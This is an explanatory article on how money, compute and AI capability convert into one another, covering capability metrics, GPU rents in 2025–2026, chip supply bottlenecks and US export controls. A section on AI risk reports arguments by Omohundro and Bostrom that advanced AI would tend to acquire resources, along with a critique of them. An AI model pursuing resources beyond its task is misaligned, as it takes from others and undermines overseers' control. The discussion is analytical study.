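# How money, compute and AI capability convert into one another

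## What does it mean to exchange money, compute and capability?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) work with three resources that they can turn, at some rate, into one another. Money pays for compute, the computing power on which AI systems run. Compute produces capability, meaning what an AI model can do, such as writing a working program or finding an error in a contract. Customers pay for the use of that capability, and their payments are money again:

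money → compute → capability → money

Each conversion has an exchange rate, which is how much of one resource a particular buyer gets for a unit of another at a given scale and date. The rate from money to compute depends largely on chip prices. Researchers estimate the rate from compute to capability by training models of different sizes and testing them. The rate from capability to money depends on customers, competitors and how much paid work a model can take over. Whether capability can earn enough money to fund further gains depends on all three rates.

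Developers use compute both to train a model and to run it. A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a program combines with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. It starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text and the program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the program makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Inference is the computation required each time someone uses the trained model. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every request. Spending more on either can raise capability. More spending on inference can help because a model often does better on a hard problem when it has the compute to work through it at length.

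### Units of compute, and what a rate leaves out

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies have used since 2023, can perform about 10^15 FLOPs a second at the precision common in training. A person doing one a second would need about 32 million years to do what the chip can do in one second.

Suppliers rent compute by the GPU-hour, which is one hour on one GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that runs most AI. An H100 GPU running at full power for an hour uses about as much electricity as a hair dryer does in half an hour. GPU-hours measure computation less precisely than FLOPs do, because newer chips do more in an hour than older ones and chips in real use spend much of their time waiting for data.

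Models process text as tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. A novel of 90,000 words is around 120,000 tokens. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two FLOP per active parameter for each token, so one that uses 100 billion parameters at a time performs about 200 billion FLOP per token. An H100 running at its theoretical peak would take 24 seconds to process the novel.

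Some of these quantities are stocks, such as cash in the bank, and others are flows, such as monthly revenue. A building full of chips is a stock that produces a flow of GPU-hours, which expire whether or not anyone uses them. A training run turns GPU-hours into another stock, the finished model, which its owner can copy at almost no cost but cannot use without buying inference. The ratio of a company's revenue this year to the price of chips that will last several years is therefore hard to interpret.

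An average price can also mislead a laboratory that is deciding whether to grow, because it needs to know the marginal price, which is the price of the extra chips. Suppose a laboratory rents 1,000 chips at $3 an hour each and then, because its supplier has run out, rents another 1,000 elsewhere at $5. Its average price is $4, but its marginal price is $5.

Some buyers can pay less than the posted price, and others cannot buy at that price at all. A large customer with a three-year contract may pay far less than the list price, while a newcomer may find no chips available at any listed price. Suppliers also turn away customers they cannot identify, and export controls close some markets altogether.

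### Three measures of capability

Dollars and FLOP both have a natural zero, and ten of either is twice as much as five. Capability has no unit like this, so researchers measure it indirectly, mostly in one of three ways.

Prediction loss is measured directly during pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%. Two losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

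The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, likens it to an IQ test. The method is to give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and to find the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores through a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

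expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model at 130 should score about 27% and a model at 150 about 73%. Because different models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The index's zero and unit are both arbitrary. Epoch AI rescales the fitted values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, is at 150. GPT-5 is 20 points higher, but calling it 15% more capable would be meaningless.

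The third measure uses human working time as its unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks on which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR researcher David Rein described the range of tasks in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Choosing which of a few files is likely to hold a password, based on their names, takes a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. The longest tasks take engineers about eight hours, such as repairing a neural network whose internal representation of words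 has been scrambled.

The calculation is short. For each model, METR fits a curve to the odds of success on a task that takes a human time t:

ln(odds of success) = a − b · log₂(t)

The odds are even where the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the horizon of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 4 minutes. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, about twelve, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

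The horizon measures how long tasks take a human, though people often misread it as how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a human. Their reliability also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for a competent newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker. The tasks also have answers that a computer can check automatically, unlike most work.

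That last limit has become more pressing as the older tasks have become too easy for models. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new assessment. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

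### Do the intervals mean anything?

All three measures can show that one model is better than another, but it is much less clear that they can show by how much. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness ranks minerals correctly by which scratches which, but the spacing between its numbers is only a convention. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, yet direct measurement puts the gap between corundum and diamond at several times the gap between topaz and corundum.

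Measures of AI capability have the same problem. Loss is an exact measure of prediction, but its definition doesn't determine how much more useful work a model can do at a loss of 1.9 than at 2.0. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the logistic curve used to fit them, and a different S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark results about as well while moving the models closer together or further apart. Epoch AI says the scale is linear in the sense that a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. For example, when the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

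The exchange rate between compute and capability depends on the unit used to measure capability. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute added 20 ECI points. Measured in points, returns would diminish steeply, because each further 20 points would require ten times as much compute as the last. But 20 points is four doublings of the time horizon, so the same tenfold increase in compute would multiply the horizon by sixteen. Measured in hours, capability would grow faster than compute. The same data could therefore be correctly reported as showing either diminishing or increasing returns.

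An hour of time horizon is not a fixed amount of capability. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and added about seven hours to a horizon of five. If every hour represented the same amount of capability, those months would have brought more progress than the entire earlier history of computing, which few people believe. The usual remedy is to take logarithms, so that each doubling counts as an equal step, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this before comparing trends. Even then the steps are uneven. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

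These estimates also have ordinary measurement error. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The human times are uncertain too, because few people succeeded at some tasks and METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) tested how much this uncertainty matters. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never shifted by more than 10%. The horizon's growth rate is therefore more certain than its level, though more data of this kind will not settle how much a doubling is worth.

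Despite the objection, we can still measure the least money needed to reach a given level of performance, such as a particular score on a particular test. That amount stays the same if the level is relabelled on another scale, provided the new scale keeps models in the same order. So we can say that a certain two-hour programming task costs so many dollars at 50% reliability, or that the compute needed for a fixed score halved in a year, but saying that capability doubled makes sense only if we name the scale.

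The round trip from money to money survives too, for an algebraic reason:

dollars out per dollar in = (compute per dollar) × (capability per unit of compute) × (revenue per unit of capability)

Capability appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so its unit cancels. Halving the unit doubles the second factor and halves the third. If the three factors are marginal rates, this is the chain rule of calculus, and it holds for any smooth relabelling of the capability scale, including nonlinear ones.

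Fixed scores have their own weakness, because developers can aim at them. If a company tunes its models to a popular benchmark, the price of that score falls faster than the price of the work the benchmark was meant to represent. The benchmarks' subject matter is also narrow. Epoch AI compared trends on four measures and found that progress had sped up on three, all of which lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools.

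### Why the question arises in AI risk

Writers on the dangers of AI discussed resources long before there was a market for tokens. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to acquire resources, even without greed or malice, unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Space, time, matter and free energy are useful for almost any goal, including chess, and the robot's goal gives it no reason to avoid taking them from others.

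*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated the idea more carefully, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought that version to a wide audience. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such aim. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that it had really made 32.

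Gallow questions this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*, which applies decision theory to an agent with randomly chosen desires and concludes that we should not consider it more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. Critics answer that the models behind this result leave out the actions at issue, those that put the agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. This reply seems fair, but it leaves open how much better that position would be and what the agent would have to give up to reach it.

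Bostrom argues that the value of a resource depends on what its owner can make of it with the available technology. With mature technology, matter and energy would serve nearly any purpose and would be easy to collect. But agents that can't easily acquire resources, or convert them into something useful, "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest in getting more, and the same can be true of agents with rivals of similar power. An AI system that could earn money but found nobody willing to rent it chips would have much less reason to keep earning than one that could use each payment to run more copies of itself.

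## How much compute does a dollar buy?

Anyone who wants compute can buy chips or rent them. Most renters go to either a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft) or a neocloud (a smaller company, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, that mainly rents out GPUs).

A supplier will buy more chips only if it expects the rent to cover the purchase price, the electricity and a return for its investors. Once it has bought them, renting them out at anything above the running cost is better than leaving them idle. Rents can therefore fall below the full cost of ownership during a glut, and they can rise far above it during a shortage because renters are bidding for a fixed number of chips.

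### The cost of owning a GPU

The cost of each hour of use is:

cost per hour = (hardware price × annual capital charge) / (8,760 × utilisation) + electricity

A year has 8,760 hours, and utilisation is the fraction of them in which the chip is doing paid work. The capital charge is the share of the purchase price that the owner must recover each year to earn a return r over a life of n years:

annual capital charge = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

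Banks use the same formula to set the yearly payment on a mortgage.

Large buyers negotiate hardware prices in private, so the price of an H100 must be estimated. Epoch AI calculates that AI chips bought in early 2023 delivered about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations a second per dollar, in 2025 dollars. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit-operations, an H100 performs about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations a second and would cost about $29,000 at that average. This figure is rough because the average covers every type of chip sold that quarter. Adding an assumed $11,000 for the chip's share of its server and network brings the hardware cost to $40,000.

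Most of the other inputs come from *The Great GPU Shortage*, a spring 2026 report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the rental market and sometimes arranges deals in it. Some suppliers spread the cost of their chips over six years, and long contracts typically earn suppliers an annual return in the teens, assumed here to be 15%. A 50-megawatt site holds about 24,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip. An H100 needs less, so using the same figure overestimates its power use. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.1 kilowatts of power costs 17 cents an hour.

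A 15% return over six years means a capital charge of 26.4%, or about $10,570 a year. At 80% utilisation the owner spreads that over 7,008 hours, at $1.51 each, and electricity brings the total to $1.68. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Chip life | 100% utilisation | 80% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.37 | $1.68 | $2.58 |
| 4 years | $1.77 | $2.17 | $3.37 |
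| 3 years | $2.17 | $2.67 | $4.17 |

The price of electricity affects the cost much less than either assumption does. Doubling it would add 17 cents, while halving the chip's life from six years to three would add about a dollar at 80% utilisation. The calculation leaves out the building, staff and repairs, so the real cost is somewhat higher.

SemiAnalysis put the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. At that rent, an owner could earn roughly 15% only if the chip stayed in demand for about six years. Many financial analysts thought this unrealistic because they expected each new generation of chips to make the last one obsolete. In early 2026, though, customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before, in some cases through 2028. One reason may be demand for open-weight models, whose parameters are published so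 that anyone with the hardware can run them. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues that this demand keeps older GPUs useful for longer.

### H100 rents since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* accompanies a price history with two measures. One is the range covering the middle half of one-year contract prices. The other is a composite index of prices from across the market that gives hyperscalers the most weight.

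| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

H100 rents fell through most of 2025 as suppliers competed to fill their chips before the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300 and GB300. The midpoint of the contract range then rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected H100 rents to fall further because Blackwell produces compute much more cheaply. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for image and video generation and for AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own and use many tokens.

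The composite index hardly moved over the same months. Suppliers of on-demand capacity, which customers can rent by the hour without a contract, tend to hold their price steady and let utilisation vary. By February they had no H100s left to rent, which a price index doesn't show.

Rents kept rising until the autumn, but the size of the increase depends on the chip and the measure. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $2.95 in May to $4.50 on 1 October, and its B300 price from $6.10 to $9.50. These prices apply to only a small part of Nebius's business. An index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds was only $2.74 in mid-October, up 4.6% in a month.

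Blackwell rents rose much faster. Ornn, which compiles indexes from completed rentals, put the B200's rent at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 six weeks later, according to Tunguz. By 8 November it was almost $10.

### The cooling of late November 2026

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown" (reported by The Information and quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). Its main example was SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and also rents out chips on a very large scale. SpaceX had cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, roughly what its largest customers were paying.

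SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which are H100s with more memory. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a Chinese account of the client report, compares this with Ornn's $6.53 for current H200 rentals. It adds that Ornn's indexes had fallen from their autumn peaks by 9% for the B200, 16% for the H200 and 24% for the B300. News stories about SpaceX's cuts add no further evidence if they rely on the SemiAnalysis report, but Ornn's data is separate.

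The returned chips are a small part of what Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found in SpaceX's share prospectus that the original agreement was for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that the payment would reach $3.1 billion a month from December, when SpaceX was due to have delivered all the capacity. It also reported that Google was paying $920 million a month under a contract to June 2029. At $5 an hour, 50,000 H200s would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6% of the $3.1 billion.

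The rest is in dispute. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more. The stated end date of 2029 doesn't settle the matter, because the agreement has a 90-day exit.

Later reports are mixed. In the week to 28 November, the B300's rental price fell another 5.7% to $10.85, but the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52 and those of the H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A few days later, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that brokers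 had seen AI startups quietly trying to rent out servers.

Musk's explanation is that the market has split. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), he says rents are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that don't need fast networking, and rising sharply for large clusters with fast links. The investor Gavin Baker adds that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs can't find enough even at prices above November's. Musk rents out GPUs and Baker invested early in Nvidia, so both gain if people believe chips are scarce. Still, their account fits SpaceX's price cuts, which applied to small clusters. So far, there is better evidence that small renters have stopped paying a premium than that there is a general glut.

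### Why there is no single price

In 2026 an H100 could rent for as little as $1.38 an hour on a marketplace or as much as $12.29 from a hyperscaler, according to IntuitionLabs. The chip is the same, but the terms and services that come with it differ.

Contract length is one reason prices differ. In January 2026, an H100 cost $2.20–3.00 an hour on demand and $1.50–2.05 on a one-year contract, usually with a quarter of the money paid in advance. Suppliers accept less on long contracts because they avoid the risk of idle chips and can borrow against the promised income. The largest AI developers sign for four or five years and take entire clusters of 50 megawatts or more. But the discount can disappear in a shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the on-demand price for long contracts to be sure of having chips later.

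Interruptible capacity is normally cheap because the supplier can take the chips back at short notice and the renter has to save work often to avoid losing it. In spring 2026, however, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s while Ornn's index for the chip was below $5. S&P Global began publishing separate daily prices for on-demand and interruptible chips in December, as 吳 (2026) reported in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*.

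A cluster's size and network matter most for training, where thousands of chips work on one model. They have to exchange results constantly, so a slow link leaves all of them waiting. The same number of chips scattered across several sites can't do the same job, though they may work well for inference, where each request needs only a few. SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic after mismatched chips and delays on the connections to its other sites made it hard to use for Grok, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

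Price indexes also differ from one another. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 the index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The lower figure covers only neoclouds and gives large rentals more weight. The higher one is the median of 36 listed on-demand prices, and it includes listings even if nobody rents at those prices. A particular customer therefore couldn't expect to negotiate a discount equal to the 29% gap.

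Comparing chips across indexes is just as unsafe. Ornn's November price for the H200 is more than twice the October price of $2.74 for the H100, a gap that seems far too large for extra memory to explain. In a single index of advertised August prices, quoted by Akash Network, the H200 cost only about a third more than the H100, at $4.47 against $3.38.

### How chips can improve while rents rise

A dollar has been buying steadily more chip performance. Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations a second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which doubles performance per dollar about every 21 months. Epoch AI still gave the 49% figure in November 2026. Chip prices have risen too, but more slowly than performance. After adjusting for inflation, a GB300 costs about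 5.5 times what the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, cost at launch.

Renters got less compute per dollar in 2026. An H100 running at its theoretical peak performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A dollar bought 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP in October 2025, when the chip rented for $1.70 an hour, and 1.5 × 10^18 in March 2026, when it rented for $2.35, a drop of 28%. Ornn's index of B200 rental prices rose almost fourfold between early March and late November. Under Epoch AI's trend, performance per dollar would improve by only about a third in that time.

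Better chips lower the cost of producing compute, but in a shortage rents depend on how much renters will pay for existing chips. When new chips are plentiful, they hold down the rents of old ones. A B200 performs a little over twice as many operations a second as an H100, so few people would pay more than half a B200's rent for an H100 if both were available. When B200s are scarce and their rents go up, H100 rents can rise too. In the August index the B200 rented for 1.84 times as much as the H100, so someone who switched got perhaps a fifth more operations per dollar, a small gain compared with the general rise in rents.

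Most of the benefit went to companies that already owned chips. At Ornn's late-November price of $10.87 an hour, a B300 in use 80% of the time would earn about $76,000 a year. At Epoch AI's average price for late 2025, that would buy the performance of more than six H100s, and a B300 matches about four at most. A year's rent could therefore pay for the chip, though not necessarily for the server around it, and no owner could count on that rent for six years.

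Epoch AI's figures also end before the full effect of a jump in memory prices, which in the first quarter of 2026 reached four or five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose, so hardware buyers in 2026 probably got less compute per dollar than the trend suggests. Some suppliers responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters, which worsened the shortage for renters.

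## Why can more money not quickly buy more compute?

Making chips and building data centers to run them usually takes longer than raising the money. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth at the leading labs.

### From wafer to working server

To make AI chips, a factory prints circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Each logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it running. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory on a shared base. Most AI chips use a method called CoWoS from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes most of the logic dies. Server makers then build the packaged chips into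 racks, which need a building with cooling and a very large power supply.

Epoch AI estimates the manufacturing times in the table below, and its *AI data centers* gives the time for buildings. SemiAnalysis reported the wait for servers, and the wait for transformers comes from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

| Stage | Time | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Made about 16 weeks before the chip ships | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced capacity |
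| High-bandwidth memory | Bought at least 8 weeks before the chip ships | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Done about 8 weeks before the chip ships | Mostly TSMC |
| Servers and installation | About three months for new Blackwell clusters in spring 2026 | Many server makers |
| Data-centre building | Under two years for the largest sites | Many developers |
| Grid and power equipment | About two and a half years for a large transformer in mid-2025 | A few makers of turbines and large transformers |

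The manufacturing times apply to customers who already have a place in the queue, and newcomers wait longer. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the GPU capacity due to open before August or September.

A stage limits output only if the AI industry is already using nearly everything it can supply. Epoch AI calculated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the other wafers went into products such as phones and computers. AI companies could in principle have had up to eight times as many wafers by outbidding other customers, but doing the same for packaging and HBM would have gained them little.

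Packaging capacity has since expanded quickly. TSMC could package 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. According to a J.P. Morgan forecast reposted by iTiger, equipment suppliers expect a further 40,000–50,000 a month, compared with about 35,000 added in 2025. The capacity to make logic chips has become tighter. SemiAnalysis listed TSMC's N3 process, which some of the newest AI chips use, among the shortages of 2026.

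Memory looks like the hardest limit at present. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects the output of AI chips through 2027 from shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, on the grounds that HBM is the bottleneck. Borecraft's *J.P. Morgan Report for Global Memory (DRAM, NAND)*, a second-hand summary, says that manufacturers have sold all their HBM through 2027 and that new factories will open in late 2027 or 2028. Existing factories can switch from ordinary memory to HBM, but a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so switching leaves less memory for phones and computers and raises its price.

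The evidence on whether power limits compute growth is mixed. SemiAnalysis reported that AI demand had pushed up the price of gas turbines, which developers can use to generate their own electricity when a grid connection is late. Li and Bye warn that slow construction could leave companies with chips they have nowhere to run. Yet Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A shortage of power may affect where companies build and which can build at all, but it hasn't stopped the largest projects.

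### How fast supply is growing

J.P. Morgan estimated in June 2026 that suppliers shipped 10.1 million new AI chips in 2025 and would ship 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. These figures, which Parekh quotes from a report in The Information, imply growth of 61% in 2026 and 43% in 2027. Deloitte's figure for 2026 is compatible, at fewer than 20 million chips bringing in about $500 billion.

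Counting chips understates the growth in compute because newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but they had twice the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Across the industry, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the change is not statistically significant. The series also ends before Nvidia recorded any sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

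The stock of working chips has grown quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, measured by how many H100s would give the same computing power. Most of this growth came from factories that companies had planned well before the shortage of 2026. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion during the year, but new factories take years to build. Suppliers also have to guess whether today's prices will last until the factories open. A memory maker could lose a great deal of money if its new factory opens during a glut.

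### How extra spending becomes higher prices

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. For compute as a whole, it is close to zero over a few weeks because the stock of chips is nearly fixed, so extra demand mostly raises rental prices. Over several years it is much higher, since high prices give suppliers a reason to build factories and power plants.

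Suppose that all buyers together spend $100 on 100 units of compute, at $1 each. Their spending doubles to $200, but suppliers can increase the stock by only 30%. The new price is:

$200 / 130 units = $1.54 per unit

The buyers spent an extra $100 but got only 30 more units, which would have cost $30 at the old price. The other $70 paid for higher prices. The marginal price was therefore $3.33 a unit, more than three times the original price.

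The same calculation works for any constant elasticity ε. Quantity is then proportional to price^ε and total spending to price^(1 + ε). If spending grows by a factor g:

quantity grows by a factor of g^(ε / (1 + ε))

price grows by a factor of g^(1 / (1 + ε))

| Supply elasticity | Extra compute when spending doubles | Price increase | Share of new money spent on higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|
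| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 41% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% | 12% |

The 30% limit equals about three months of growth for an industry whose stock of compute tripled in a year. Demand can grow much faster than that. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about the first three months of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. In May, Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

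Memory is an extreme example of higher spending raising prices more than supply. According to the Borecraft summary, J.P. Morgan expects sales of DRAM, which includes HBM, to rise from $143 billion in 2025 to $634 billion in 2026. Even if manufacturers shipped 30% more DRAM, about 91% of the extra revenue would come from higher prices. Part of that would reflect a shift towards HBM, which costs more per gigabyte, but most of the extra money would still buy no additional memory.

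These calculations apply to all buyers together, but a single laboratory can double its compute by outbidding other customers, even if no supplier doubles its output. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total. In Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expect this to continue because Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each unit of compute than their rivals, so can pay more for it. If they are right, a shortage slows the whole industry's growth and concentrates compute in the companies that earn the most from it.

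### Who collects the scarcity profit

Spending that doesn't produce more compute becomes extra profit for whoever controls the scarce part. In 2026 a large share of that profit has gone to memory makers. Nvidia was already charging about four times the direct cost of its products in the financial year that ended in January 2025, when its gross margin was about 75%.

SemiAnalysis expected the shortage to most benefit GPU rental companies that had short contracts, many H100s or new capacity about to open. A supplier that signed a four-year lease before the shortage has to keep charging the agreed rent, so its customer benefits instead. Some customers have split up the clusters they rent and sublet them.

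Suppliers have used their position to get better terms as well as higher rents. Some AI companies now pay more than 20% upfront on contracts of four years or longer, which used to be unusual. The hourly price doesn't reflect this prepayment, which makes compute more expensive for a company that has to borrow the money.

Renters accept all this because AI is worth much more to them than it costs. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times their price, rents could rise far before customers cut back. But the firm has an interest in a busy rental market, and the late-November fall in some rents suggests there is a limit to what small renters will pay.

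### Export controls

For some buyers, the main constraint is legal. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop and run the most capable models. It relaxed one part of the policy in January 2026, and according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials would now consider exports of chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. One condition is a certification that the United States has enough supply of its own, which could be hard to obtain during a shortage.

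Chinese companies could also rent compute from data centres in other countries. Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips stayed abroad. BIS (2026), the US bureau that administers the controls, confirmed this in guidance in May. But a company based elsewhere could buy the chips and let Chinese customers use them over the internet.

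A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this arrangement. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, where one unit is a trillion bit-operations a second. An H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s.

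Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Operators already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many US-owned companies.

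Unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. A company in that position might have plenty of money and still be unable to buy the compute it wants.

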